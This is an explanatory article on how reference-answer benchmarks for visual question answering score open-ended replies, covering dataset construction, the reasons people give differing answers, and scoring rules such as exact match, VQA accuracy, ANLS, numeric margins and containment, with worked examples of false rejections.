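# How benchmarks score open-ended questions about images when several answers are valid

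## What is a reference-answer benchmark for questions about images?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering natural-language questions about images. Researchers use it to test vision-language models, AI systems that take images and text as input and usually reply in text. A VQA benchmark is a fixed collection of images and questions with a rule for scoring the replies. In a reference-answer benchmark, each question comes with one or more stored answers, and a reply earns credit if it matches a stored answer closely enough.

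*Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal, 2023) uses the question "What are the sticks for?", asked about a picture of skiers, to illustrate how a correct answer can receive no credit. "Balance", "pushing" and "skating" are all reasonable answers. A person marking by hand would probably accept any of the three, but a program that compares strings of letters accepts only answers that somebody wrote down beforehand.

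### Terms

The question about the sticks is open-ended, meaning the model answers in its own words instead of choosing from a list of options. An answer stored with the question is called a reference answer, though many papers call it the ground truth or the gold answer.

Suppose the only reference answer for the ski poles is "balance". The reply "for balancing" is an equivalent answer, because it means the same thing. The reply "pushing" is an alternative answer, because it is also true of ski poles but differs in content from the reference. This distinction matters for fixing the scoring, because someone who has never seen the picture can tell that "for balancing" means "balance", but judging whether "pushing" is also right requires looking at the picture or knowing something about skiing.

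A false rejection occurs when the scoring rule marks a correct reply wrong. "For balancing" and "pushing" are both false rejections if the rule requires identical strings. A false acceptance occurs when the rule marks a wrong reply correct. This can happen because the reference is wrong. In *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'*, Luo, Sampat and colleagues (2021) give the example of a question about whether a door and a logo have the same colour. The stored answer is "yes", but the door is white and the logo is green, so a model that wrongly answers "yes" gets credit. A loose rule can also cause false acceptances. For example, a rule that only searched the reply for the word "balance" would accept "decoration, not balance".

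Under-credit is the amount by which false rejections lower a model's score. It depends on both the model and the benchmark. A model whose wording resembles the reference answers will lose little, while one that interprets images equally well but words its answers differently may lose much more.

### Where the reference answers come from

Four datasets cover the main ways of obtaining reference answers.

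| Dataset | Who writes the question | Reference answers per question | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA (2015), photographs | a crowd worker | ten, from ten other workers | 614,163 questions |
| VQAv2 | questions from VQA, paired with additional images | ten, from ten workers | about 1.1 million image-question pairs |
| Visual Genome | a crowd worker | one, from the same worker | 1,773,258 question-answer pairs |
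| GQA | a program | one, read from a scene graph | 22 million questions, 1.7 million after balancing |

In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) set out a free-form, open-ended version of the task. Earlier datasets were narrower; one limited answers to 16 basic colours or 894 object categories. For the new dataset, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, wrote questions about photographs of everyday scenes. The instructions described a smart robot that could already recognise objects, places and facial expressions. Workers had to stump it with a question that any human could easily answer while looking at the picture.

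Ten other workers then answered each question. They had to give "a brief phrase and not a complete sentence", stay on topic and leave out their opinions. They also marked "no", "maybe" or "yes" for whether they thought their answer was correct.

Each question went to ten people because more than one answer might be right. Agrawal and colleagues mention a question to which "white", "tan" and "off-white" could all be correct answers, and they note that people sometimes disagree outright, with some saying "yes" and others "no". The ten answers give the scoring rule a small sample of what people say, but the sample is often narrow. Questions about photographs drew an average of 2.70 different answers each, a figure that includes the many yes/no questions, which leave little room for variety. Of ten people who look at the skiers, seven may well answer "balance" and three "pushing", in which case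 "skating" is not among the references, however reasonable it is.

VQAv2 kept the ten answers per question but chose the images differently. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, had noticed that a model could do well on the first dataset while making little use of the picture. "Tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is". So they showed workers a question, its answer and 24 pictures similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. Ten new workers then answered the question for the chosen picture. For about 9% of the questions, their most common answer was still the old one. Goyal and colleagues attributed this to disagreement between people or to a mistake by the worker who had picked the picture.

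A single reference answer doesn't show whether a question has other valid answers. For *Visual Genome* (2016), a collection of some 108,000 photographs with very detailed labels, the worker who wrote a question also wrote its answer, as concisely as possible. The instructions told workers to avoid ambiguous and speculative questions, and to ask only questions that a person could answer with the image but not without it. Three workers then voted on each question and answer pair, which entered the dataset if at least two judged it correct. This check removes mistakes and vague or subjective material. It establishes that the stored answer is correct, but not that it is the only correct answer. If a worker had written "What are the sticks for?" with the answer "balance", the voters could reasonably have approved it, and the dataset would not include "pushing", which is also a valid answer.

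In *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019), a program produces both the question and the answer. It works from the scene graphs of Visual Genome, which are structured lists of the objects in a picture, their attributes (such as colour or material) and the relations between them. Hudson and Manning first cleaned up the graphs' vocabulary. The program then picks an object or relation from a graph, fills in a question template and reads the answer off the graph. A graph with a red apple on a table can yield "What color is the apple on the table, red or green?", with "red" as the reference answer. The dataset has 1,878 possible answers.

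Hudson and Manning were aware of alternative answers and designed the program to avoid some of them. It does not generate questions about what object is on the table, because several things may be there. "What are the sticks for?" is also unlikely to arise, since the graphs record objects, attributes and relations, not purposes. But a correct answer can still be marked wrong if it is worded differently from the stored one. Luo and colleagues cite the question "Who is holding the bat?", for which GQA stores "batter", so a model that replies "batsman" gets no credit.

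Many later datasets apply the same method to different subjects. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on vision-language models, describes several of them: OK-VQA's questions require outside knowledge, TextVQA's are about writing in photographs, and DocVQA's are about scanned documents. VizWiz consists of pictures that blind or low-vision people took with their phones and the questions they asked about them. Many of these pictures are blurred or badly framed, and a good number of the questions have no answer.

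### Why comparing strings once worked

In the 2015 dataset, 89.32% of the answers about photographs were single words, and most of the rest had two or three. Agrawal and colleagues wrote that this brevity made automatic evaluation feasible. About half of the questions had "yes", "no" or a number for an answer, and there are few ways to write "yes" or "2". Light cleaning before the comparison, such as converting to lowercase and removing articles, eliminated much of the remaining variation. Agrawal and colleagues also considered comparing answers by similarity of meaning, but decided against it because the measures available then tended to group words like "left" and "right", which a test of vision has to distinguish.

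The design of the models helped at least as much. The models that Agrawal and colleagues built picked each reply from a fixed list instead of writing it. The list held the 1,000 most frequent answers in the dataset's training and validation portions. One component turned the image into a list of numbers, another did the same for the question, and a final stage combined the two and gave each of the 1,000 answers a probability. The most probable answer became the reply. Goyal and colleagues report that the model that won the 2016 VQA Challenge worked the same way with a list of 3,000 answers.

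A model of this kind can hardly give an answer in the wrong format, because every answer it can produce is a string that workers had written many times under the same instructions as the people who supplied the reference answers. It will not output "for balancing" if the workers nearly always wrote "balance". However, it could not produce some correct answers, since the list of 1,000 covered 82.67% of the answers people had given in those two portions. This limit came mainly from the model, not the scoring rule.

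Mañas and colleagues stress a further advantage of training and testing on the same dataset, which is that models could adapt to the distribution of answers in the test. They probably adapted to more than wording. If workers tend to mention balance when they see ski poles, a model trained on their answers will learn to do the same, and will choose "balance" over "pushing" for reasons unrelated to the picture. The old arrangement therefore mostly hid equivalent answers and reduced the number of alternative ones, but it provided no way to recognise either. A model that picked "pushing" from its list when all ten workers had written "balance" got no credit in 2015, and would get none now.

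### What changed when models began to write free text

Newer models, such as Flamingo, BLIP-2 and LLaVA, generate their replies. They connect an image-processing component to a large language model, which composes the reply piece by piece from its whole vocabulary. Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, credit these three with making free-form answering normal. Asked about the sticks, a model of this type may reply, "These are ski poles, which skiers use to push off and to keep their balance." This is a better answer for a person than "balance", and it contains two of the reasonable answers, but it doesn't exactly match any likely reference answer.

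In the same years, researchers increasingly tested models on datasets the models had not trained on, either directly or after training them on a different dataset. Mañas and colleagues regard this as the main reason the old rule became too strict. A model tested this way cannot learn the habits of the people who wrote the reference answers, so its answers may differ from theirs in format, level of detail or interpretation of the question.

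The difference between a valid reply and the stored answer can be very small. Ye and colleagues describe a photograph of a jet on a runway with the question "What airline is this?" The model replies "Air France", the stored answer is "Airfrance", and the benchmark marks the reply wrong because of the space. Acceptable replies can vary even more when the question is about written text. If a sign reads "STOP", then "Stop sign" and "The sign says STOP" are also acceptable, but not all of these replies will pass a strict comparison.

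A common remedy is to put the old restriction into the prompt. Ye and colleagues, for example, told their models, "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." Mañas and colleagues object to the related practice of adjusting the format of a model's answers until they resemble the references. They think the need for it comes from a flawed scoring rule, which should not influence how people build models. Asking for brevity also has a practical limit, because it removes full sentences but doesn't change answers that are already short, such as "Air France" and "pushing."

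### What the scores are for today

*Frontier Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of developments up to 2026, describes a shift in testing from short questions about single images towards long videos, spatial reasoning and models that operate computers or robots. It also finds that matching replies against stored answers is still widely used, even though generative models often give correct but wordy answers.

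Developers still report such scores when they release a model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) includes results on InfographicVQA, a benchmark of questions about posters that combine text and graphics, scored by a string comparison that tolerates small spelling differences. The largest Gemma 4 model scores 92.0, compared with 70.6 for the largest model of the previous generation. The newer model wrote out its reasoning before answering and the older one did not, so the gap reflects more than a difference in visual perception. Two other Gemma 4 models score 89.3 and 88.4, a difference that may be too small to matter to a reader choosing between them.

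According to Ye and colleagues, people use a model's score to summarize how good it is, its rejected replies to summarize its failures, and the differences between benchmarks to judge where it is strong or weak. A developer who reads the rejected replies to decide what to fix next will find the reply to the airline question among them. The model had read the name on the plane correctly, so there is nothing in its vision to fix.

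## Why can one question about an image have several valid answers?

People often give different answers to the same question about the same image. *CrowdVerge* (Gurari and Grauman, 2017) measured how often this happens for 461,360 questions, each answered by ten crowd workers. Most of the questions came from the 2015 VQA dataset, which includes both photographs and clip-art scenes. Another 1,499 came from VizWiz, a collection of blind people's photographs and questions. Two answers counted as the same if their text matched exactly after light cleaning.

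| Source | Answer type | All ten workers agree | At most one disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA, photographs | yes/no | 54% | 74% |
| VQA, photographs | number | 35% | 49% |
| VQA, photographs | other | 22% | 35% |
| VQA, clip art | yes/no | 57% | 74% |
| VQA, clip art | number | 65% | 79% |
| VQA, clip art | other | 22% | 36% |
| VizWiz | all types | 9% | 20% |

For 53% of the questions across all three sources, at most one worker disagreed with the others. Workers mostly agreed on yes/no questions, though some of these ask for an opinion ("Does this picture look scary?"). They disagreed more about numbers in photographs than in clip art, and Gurari and Grauman suspect this is because real scenes more often contain many objects to count.

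These figures understate agreement because synonyms count as different answers. For VizWiz, Gurari and Grauman counted more answers as the same, such as "dr pepper" and "dr pepper soda", but agreement was still far lower than for other datasets.

For 99% of the questions about photographs, at least two workers gave the same answer. Some agreement is guaranteed on yes/no questions, because ten people choosing between two answers cannot all differ. One exception appears in an earlier version of the study, *Visual Question* (Gurari and Grauman, 2016), where ten workers gave ten different answers to the question "Why is the woman's head blurry?" about a picture. Among these, "minor" and "underage" mean the same thing, "ghost" and "photoshop" are different explanations, and "no" doesn't answer the question.

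The wording of a question is a good indication of how much its answers will vary. In *Visual Question Answer Diversity*, Yang, Grauman and Gurari (2018) measured this variation as entropy, E = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of workers who gave answer i. The value is 0 if all ten workers agree and 3.32 if all ten differ. If seven answer "balance" and three answer "pushing", it is 0.88. Yang and colleagues trained a simple model to predict the entropy before anyone had answered. On the VQA photographs, predictions from the question alone correlated with the true values at 0.62, compared with 0.09 for predictions from the image alone. On VizWiz, the two were about equally useful, at 0.20 and 0.21. Image analysis has improved a great deal since 2018, so a newer model might make better predictions from the images.

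### Nine reasons for different answers

Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019) asked crowd workers why answers to the same visual question differ, in *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* They used 44,955 questions whose ten answers were not all identical, 29,921 from VizWiz and 15,034 from VQA 2.0 (also called VQAv2). Five workers saw each question with its picture and answers, and ticked every reason that applied from a list of nine.

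| Reason | Source of the problem | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality image | question and image | the picture is too small, out of focus or shows nothing |
| Answer not present | question and image | the picture is good but doesn't show the answer, so some people guess |
| Invalid | question and image | there is no proper question |
| Difficult | question and image | answering takes expertise or much effort, such as counting a field full of sheep |
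| Ambiguous | question and image | question and picture together allow more than one interpretation |
| Subjective | question and image | the question asks for an opinion, for example about beauty or fashion |
| Synonyms | answers | same idea in different words ("round", "circular") |
| Granularity | answers | same idea at different levels of detail ("plane", "Boeing") |
| Spam | answers | someone gave an inadequate answer to a simple question |

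Bhattacharya and colleagues generally counted a reason if at least two of the five workers had ticked it. By that standard, ambiguity applied to 81.3% of the questions, granularity to 72.9%, synonyms to 68.3% and spam to about 1.1%. Granularity was more common than synonyms by these percentages, although one sentence in the paper lists them in the opposite order. Their later experiment on predicting the reasons also supports granularity being more common, because the score for random guessing roughly equals the share of questions with each reason, and that score is higher for granularity in both datasets.

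Answers differed for similar reasons in VizWiz and VQA 2.0, with a few exceptions. Low-quality images affected 23.8% of VizWiz questions and 2.6% of VQA 2.0 questions, while difficulty affected about 3% of VizWiz questions and 12% of VQA 2.0 questions.

The shares add up to far more than 100% because answers to one question can differ for several reasons. More than 55% of the questions had exactly three reasons, usually ambiguity, granularity and synonyms. The reasons overlap partly because the labels describe a set of ten answers rather than a pair. For example, the question about the blurry head could be labelled for synonyms because of "minor" and "underage", for ambiguity because of "ghost" and "photoshop", and for spam because of "no".

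The reasons also encourage each other. Someone who is unsure what a question is after must also guess how much detail to give and which word to choose. Bhattacharya and colleagues give the example of "money", "currency" and "10 dollar bill". To measure the link between reasons A and B, they calculated

(P(B | A) − P(B | not A)) / (1 − P(B | not A)),

which is 0 if B is equally common with and without A, and 1 if B is always present when A is. For synonyms as A and granularity as B, the score was 92% in VizWiz and 76% in VQA 2.0. The plain share of synonym questions that also had a granularity problem is at least as high as this score.

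The most important result for scoring is that the answers alone seldom caused the disagreement. Synonyms, granularity or spam were the only reasons for disagreement in only about 4% of the VizWiz questions and 2% of those from VQA 2.0. A program that recognised every synonym and every difference in detail would therefore reconcile many pairs of answers, but would rarely reconcile all ten answers to a disputed question. These figures describe disagreement between people, not how often a scoring rule rejects a model's correct reply.

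The percentages also depend on how many workers must agree on a reason for it to count. According to the supplement by Bhattacharya and colleagues, 80% of the VQA 2.0 questions had problems both in the answers and in the question or image when two workers had to agree. When all five had to agree, the figure fell to 8%, and only 2,775 of the 15,034 questions still had any reason.

"Ambiguous" was probably the loosest label. *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and colleagues, 2023) reserves the word for cases in which people are in effect answering different questions. The researchers started with the VQA 2.0 examples that the 2019 workers had called ambiguous, used a program to rank the likeliest cases, and showed 1,249 of them to new annotators, who judged 307 to be ambiguous. Many examples with the 2019 label lacked visual evidence instead, such as a question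 about where the white wine bottle is when no such bottle is visible in the picture. The stricter count is probably too low because, as the researchers acknowledge, someone who has settled on one interpretation of a question finds it increasingly hard to see another. The true share of ambiguous questions is uncertain, though ambiguity is clearly common.

### Do different answers describe different parts of the picture?

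Two people might disagree because they are looking at different things, or because they describe the same thing differently. In *VQA Therapy*, Chen, Anjum and Gurari (2023) tested which was happening by marking the region of the image that each answer referred to. They began with 27,741 questions from VizWiz and VQAv2 that had at least two different answers, each given by two or more of the ten original workers. Two new workers then checked whether each answer was correct and outlined the part of the image that supported it. To compare two outlines, they divided the area the outlines shared by the total area they covered. They kept an answer if this ratio was at least 75% for the two workers' outlines, and used the larger outline. Outlines for two different answers counted as the same region if the ratio was above 90%.

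In the final set of 5,825 questions, the different answers to a question were based on the same region of the image in 84.3% of cases and on different regions in 15.7%. Different regions were more common in VizWiz (22%) than in VQAv2 (7%). People often based their answers on different regions when the question was about text, such as the writing on a package, but usually used the same region when it was about colour.

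Even where the regions differed, they usually overlapped. Chen and colleagues suspect that people were often looking at the same object but focusing on different details. The regions were completely separate in only 99 questions, less than 2% of the set. One of these was about what was above a cooktop, and the answers were "cabinets" and "hood".

Chen and colleagues' selection probably makes answers that rely on different regions of an image look rarer than they are. They removed questions with an answer that needed several regions, as well as answers for which the two outlines did not match, where it is least clear what people were looking at. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) summarises eye-tracking work by Hindennach and colleagues that also links disagreement to different gaze patterns.

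### Which differences can a comparison of texts settle?

Four of the nine reasons matter most for scoring because they can produce several valid answers. Synonyms express the same meaning in different words, differences in granularity describe the same object at different levels of detail, and ambiguity and subjectivity lead to answers with different content.

People can give the same answer in different words. Asked what temperature a device is set to, people in the VQA Therapy dataset answered "77" and "77 degrees". A good text-comparison method can recognise that these answers are equivalent, even though they don't match character for character.

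People often name the same object differently, even when it is clear which object is meant. *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs* (2024) describes the ManyNames dataset, in which about 35 people named each of 25,000 objects marked with a red box. More than 90% of the objects received more than one name, and the average was 5.7. Some of these names are synonyms, and others differ in how specific they are.

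Comparing a reply with the reference answer can show that the reply is true if it is more general than the reference, but not if it is more specific. Suppose the reference answer for a picture of an aircraft is "Boeing" and the reply is "plane". The reply must be true, but whether it is specific enough depends on the question. "Plane" answers "What is this?" but not "What make of plane is this?" If the reference answer is "plane" and the reply is "Boeing", the aircraft might be an Airbus, so the reply can only be checked against the picture.

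Valid answers to the same question can differ in content. For a picture of a blue children's T-shirt, the question "What kind of shirt is this?" can be answered "blue", "child's" or "small". *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* explains this with a theory from linguistics, in which the meaning of a question is a set of competing possible answers. Someone who says "blue" is choosing among colours, while someone who says "child's" is thinking of adult shirts as the alternative. In conversation, context would usually make clear which set is meant. For example, a parent sorting laundry wants to hear "child's", and a person choosing an outfit wants to hear "blue". The crowd workers who answered the question had no such context and could not ask what was meant.

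These are alternative answers, and checking them generally requires the image. If the reference answer is "blue", the text doesn't show whether the shirt is also small. The cooktop question is another example, because its wording fits two regions of the image. This is called focus ambiguity, and researchers have built separate datasets for it. General knowledge can make an alternative answer plausible, as with "pushing" for ski poles, but it can't confirm what a particular picture shows.

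### Valid disagreement and error

People's answers sometimes differ because some of them are wrong. Spam is rare, but honest mistakes are common, even when a question has only one right answer. *AiR* (2020), a study of human attention, removed ambiguous questions and checked that each stored answer was correct and unique. Twenty paid participants then answered the questions while wearing an eye-tracking headset. They were right 77.6% of the time on average, and 934 questions received both correct and incorrect answers.

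An answer that looks wrong can be another valid interpretation. For a set of counting questions in *A Study of Commonsense Reasoning over Visual Object Properties* (2025), two annotators gave the same number in only 70% of cases. Some of the disagreement came from details that were hard to make out, and some from unclear criteria. For instance, people could reasonably disagree about whether to count a knife with a metal blade and a wooden handle as a metal object.

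A common way to separate valid answers from mistakes is to require that several people give the same answer. Chen and colleagues report that about 36% of the questions in VizWiz and VQAv2 have more than one answer given by at least two of the ten workers. Requiring agreement removes most careless answers, but also valid answers that only one person thought of, such as "skating" for the ski poles. Collecting more answers helps against mistakes because the majority eventually outvotes them, but Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out that it may never produce a consensus on an ambiguous question.

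A second check can catch errors that several people share. For ManyNames, a new group of workers reviewed the names. According to *The Impact of Familiarity on Naming Variation* (2023), most of the inadequate names referred to the wrong object, such as "ball" when the box in the image marked something else. Reviewers have to look at the image to find this kind of error.

VQA 2.0 workers labelled their confidence in each answer as "yes", "maybe" or "no". In *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement*, Lan, Frassinelli and Plank (2024) converted these labels to 1, 0.5 and 0.01, then divided 3,248 disputed questions into three equal groups by average confidence. The least confident group averaged 4.82 different answers per question. The most confident group, with an average confidence of 0.98, still averaged 3.06. Guesswork therefore accounts for only part of the variety, although people can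 be confident and wrong.

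## How do the standard scoring rules decide which answers earn credit?

Researchers usually score a model with the benchmark's own rule so that their results are comparable with earlier ones. *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025), for example, uses three rules for six benchmarks: VQA accuracy for VQAv2 and TextVQA; ANLS, a measure of spelling similarity, for DocVQA and InfographicVQA; and, for the chart benchmarks ChartQA and ChartQAPro, a rule that allows a margin of error in numbers. Under all three rules, a program compares the reply with the reference answers without using the image.

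### Clean-up and exact match

Before comparing two answers, the program usually removes differences that don't affect the meaning. VQA's *Results Format Overview*, the official description of how the VQA datasets score replies, lists these steps:

- change all letters to lowercase
- remove full stops, except decimal points
- turn number words into digits
- remove "a", "an" and "the"
- add missing apostrophes, so that "dont" becomes "don't"
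- replace other punctuation with a space, except apostrophes and colons, and delete commas between digits

Apostrophes stay because removing them would turn "girl's" into "girls", and colons stay because they often appear in times, such as 2:50 pm. The reference answers go through the same steps.

Exact match then gives all or nothing:

score = 1 if the cleaned reply is identical to a cleaned reference answer, and 0 otherwise.

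The reference answer to GQA's question about the colour of the apple is "red". Clean-up turns the reply "Red." into "red", which scores 1. The reply "It is red" has two extra words after clean-up, so it scores 0, the same as "green".

The clean-up steps vary between benchmarks. In *Open-ended VQA benchmarking of Vision-Language models by exploiting Classification datasets*, Ging, Bravo and Brox (2024) turned collections of labelled images into open-ended questions. They changed letters to lowercase, removed everything except letters and digits, and tidied the spaces, but they didn't remove articles. As a result, "a dog" doesn't match "dog", although it would with the VQA steps. Two papers can therefore both report exact match but use slightly different rules.

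Exact match gives no credit to a model that always answers in sentences. LLaVA scored 0.00% when Ging and colleagues tested it on the VQAv2 validation questions, although some of its answers were reasonable.

### VQA accuracy

VQA accuracy compares the reply with each of ten workers' answers and counts the exact matches. Agrawal and colleagues gave the formula as

accuracy = min(n / 3, 1),

where n is the number of workers who gave the same answer as the model. By this formula, three matches are enough for full credit.

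The official program adds a step. According to VQA, it averages the result over every possible set of nine workers, to make the scores consistent with those reported for people. (A worker's own answer can only be compared with the other nine.) There are ten such sets, each leaving out one worker. If two workers gave the model's answer, both are present in eight of the sets and only one is present in the other two, so the score is

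(8 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.6.

The same calculation gives 0.3 for one match, 0.9 for three, and full credit of 1 for four or more. Ging and colleagues use the shorter form min(1, 0.3 × n), which gives the same values.

Suppose a picture shows a dog on the right, standing half on a sidewalk and half on grass, next to a bench. The question is "Where is the dog?" Of ten workers, five answer "right", two answer "on the right", two answer "sidewalk" and one answers "grass".

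| Reply | Matching workers | min(n / 3, 1) | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| on the right | 2 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| sidewalk | 2 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| grass | 1 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| next to the bench | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five replies are true. Seven of the ten workers said that the dog was on the right, but the program counts their two wordings separately. "On the right" becomes "on right" after clean-up and matches only the answers from the two workers who included "on". Although it is equivalent to "right", it earns no more than "sidewalk", which is an alternative answer. "On the right side" would earn nothing.

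The workers would also score poorly. Scored against the other nine, the five who wrote "right" each get 1, the four who wrote "on the right" or "sidewalk" each get 1/3, and the one who wrote "grass" gets 0. Their average is 0.63, although none of them made a mistake.

VQA accuracy can give credit to alternative answers, but only to common ones. If seven workers say that ski poles are for "balance" and three say "pushing", then "balance" scores 1, "pushing" scores 0.9, and "skating", which none of them said, scores 0.

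The highest possible score for a question depends on how many workers gave its most common answer. If ten workers give ten different answers, any reply matches at most one of them, so no model can score more than 0.3. This is the case for the question about why the woman's head is blurry, where "ghost", "photoshop" and the non-answer "no" each earn 0.3. For photographs, at least two workers nearly always agree, but two matching answers only raise the limit to 0.6, and three raise it to 0.9.

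### ANLS

Exact match gives no credit to a model that finds the right word in a picture but gets one letter wrong, so that model scores the same as one that looked at the wrong sign. *Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (Biten, Tito and colleagues, 2019) introduced average normalised Levenshtein similarity (ANLS) to separate these two failures. The paper's dataset, ST-VQA, contains questions that people can answer only by reading text in a photograph.

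The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one into the other. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a character. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer string, as *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025) sets out, gives the normalised distance NL, which lies between 0 and 1. The score for one reply and one reference answer is

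s = 1 − NL if NL < 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

If a question has several reference answers, the highest score counts, and ANLS is the average of these scores over all questions. Biten and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 because a reply that gets half of the characters wrong probably comes from the wrong piece of text.

The following scores use lowercase strings, as *InfographicVQA* (2021) specifies.

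| Reference | Reply | Edits | Length of longer string | NL | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfrance | Air France | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Airfrance | The airline is Air France | 16 | 25 | 0.64 | 0 |
| balance | balancing | 3 | 9 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| balance | for balancing | 7 | 13 | 0.54 | 0 |
| batter | batsman | 4 | 7 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 80202 | 80203 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

ANLS handles the missing space in "Airfrance" well, but a full sentence with the same information scores 0. Every extra character requires at least one edit, so a reply at least twice as long as the reference has an NL of 0.5 or more and scores 0 regardless of its content. Short reference answers therefore allow very few extra characters. If the reference is "77", the reply "77 degrees" scores 0.

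A second reference answer can keep a correct answer from scoring 0 because of its wording. For a question about the exit number on a street sign, ST-VQA stores both "2" and "Exit 2". With only "2" stored, "Exit 2" would score 0. Most ST-VQA questions have one reference answer, though, and none has more than two. Biten and colleagues considered one sufficient because the text in a picture usually determines the answer. To check, they collected ten answers each for 1,000 questions, and the majority agreed with the original answer for 84.1% of them.

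The last row of the table shows the opposite problem. A DocVQA question asks for a ZIP code, and the reference answer is "80202". A reply with one wrong digit names a different place but earns 0.8, more than "balancing" earns for "balance". Partial credit makes sense for a misspelled name, which a reader can still recognise, but a number with a wrong digit is usually just wrong.

DocVQA nevertheless uses ANLS as its main measure. In *DocVQA* (2020), Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar said they chose it because no text-recognition software is perfect, and they also reported exact-match accuracy. Human volunteers scored 0.981 by ANLS and 94.36% by exact match. The 5.64% of human answers that didn't match exactly must therefore have averaged about 0.66 by ANLS, which suggests that many were near misses. The best model in the paper scored 0.665 and 55.77%, so its inexact answers averaged only about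 0.24. Ye and colleagues also found that ANLS preserves part of the credit that newer models would otherwise lose on DocVQA.

The choice between these two measures can decide which system wins. *ICDAR 2019 Competition on Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (Biten, Tito and colleagues, 2019) reports both for the systems that entered a contest on ST-VQA. In the task without a list of candidate answers, the system VTA won with an ANLS of 0.282, ahead of QAQ with 0.256. QAQ scored higher on exact match, with 19.19% against VTA's 18.13%.

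ANLS remains in use, with the same threshold, in work such as *DocIntent* (2026), which tests models on photographed documents. ANLS is unsuitable for long answers, because two people who summarise a document in a paragraph will rarely choose the same characters in the same order, even if they agree on everything. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) applied it to a benchmark whose English reference answers have a median length of 264 characters. On a scale of 0 to 100, ANLS stayed between 0.0 and 8.7 in every test condition, while a judge's scores for the same answers ranged from 37 to 92. One model got 91.8 from the judge and 0.0 from ANLS.

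Some benchmarks now combine ANLS with stricter checks. *ICDAR2026 Competition on Multimodal Reasoning over Documents in Multiple Domains* (2026) describes a program that first tests whether the reply and the reference are the same quantity with the same unit, or the same calendar date, so "23 Sep 1970" matches "1970-09-23". If no strict test succeeds, the program uses ANLS, and each answer's final score is 1 or 0. By this description, a number with a wrong digit fails the strict test but could apparently still pass under ANLS.

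### A margin for numbers

Reading a value off a chart often involves estimation, particularly if the bars have no labels. Masry, Do and colleagues (2022), in *ChartQA*, therefore accept a numeric reply v for a reference answer r if

|v − r| ≤ 0.05 × |r|.

A numeric answer can be up to 5% too high or too low and still earn credit. Any other answer must match exactly. The 5% margin comes from an earlier chart dataset, PlotQA, and was meant to allow for small errors by programs that converted a chart into a table of numbers before answering.

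The reference answer to one ChartQA question, about the peak value of an orange line, is 87. The margin is 5%, or 4.35, so every whole number from 83 to 91 earns full credit. For a reference answer of 7, the margin is only 0.35, so a count of seven objects must be exactly right. The smallest count with any leeway is 20, for which 19 and 21 also pass.

The formula's tolerance is far too wide for years. Another ChartQA question asks in which year opinions about Brazil's economy diverged the most. The answer is 2015, and 5% of 2015 is just over 100. If the program treats years as ordinary numbers, it accepts any year from 1915 to 2115, which presumably includes every year on the chart.

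ChartQAPro, a harder successor, closes this gap. According to *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026), which uses both benchmarks, ChartQAPro requires an exact match for years, keeps the 5% margin for other numbers and applies ANLS to text. In *ChartQAPro*, Masry, Islam and colleagues (2025) were stricter when reviewing their own reference answers, accepting differences of less than 1% for estimated values.

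Many chart benchmarks use the 5% margin, and *ChartAgent* (2025) lists about ten papers that apply it. That study also tried wider margins, up to 15%. Accuracy rose, but the study's own system ranked first at every margin.

The margin covers only one way in which correct answers to chart questions differ. In ChartQA, two workers answered each human-written question, and their answers matched exactly in 61.04% of cases. The researchers also checked a sample of 500 by hand and found 78.55% agreement when they allowed for typing errors and differences such as "86.33" and "86.3" or "3$" and "3 dollars". The margin lets "86.33" match "86.3", but "3$" matches "3 dollars" only if the program can extract the number 3 from both strings. The margin doesn't help if a model writes "US" for "United States".

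### Containment

The containment rule gives credit if the reference answer appears anywhere in the reply:

score = 1 if the reply contains at least one reference answer, and 0 otherwise.

*Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes OCRBench, a test of text recognition, as giving credit to a reply that contains the reference answer. This rule suits models that answer in sentences. If the reference is "Air France", the reply "The airline is Air France" gets full credit, but the same reply would fail if the reference were "Airfrance", because of the space.

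Ging and colleagues scored the same models by exact match and by containment. On the VQAv2 validation questions, LLaVA scored 0.00% by exact match and 55.66% by containment. A version of BLIP-2, which gives short answers, scored 63.13% and 64.80%. Most of the gap between the two models under exact match was therefore due to the length of their answers. The researchers also asked people to judge both models' answers. Containment correlated with the human scores at 0.906, and exact match at 0.525.

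With ten reference answers, the formula is still min(1, 0.3 × n), but n counts the reference answers that the reply contains instead of those it matches exactly. For the invented question about the dog, the reply "The dog is on the right, on the sidewalk" contains the answers of nine workers and scores 1, while exact match would give it 0. But "The dog is on the left and looking right" also scores 1, because it contains "right", which five workers wrote.

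Ging and colleagues note that containment gives full credit to a reply that lists many possibilities, even if only one of them is correct. A model that named five airlines for every plane would do well on the airline question, though its answers would be useless to a passenger. Ging and colleagues also warn that containment may agree less well with human judgement once researchers tune their models' settings to score well on it.

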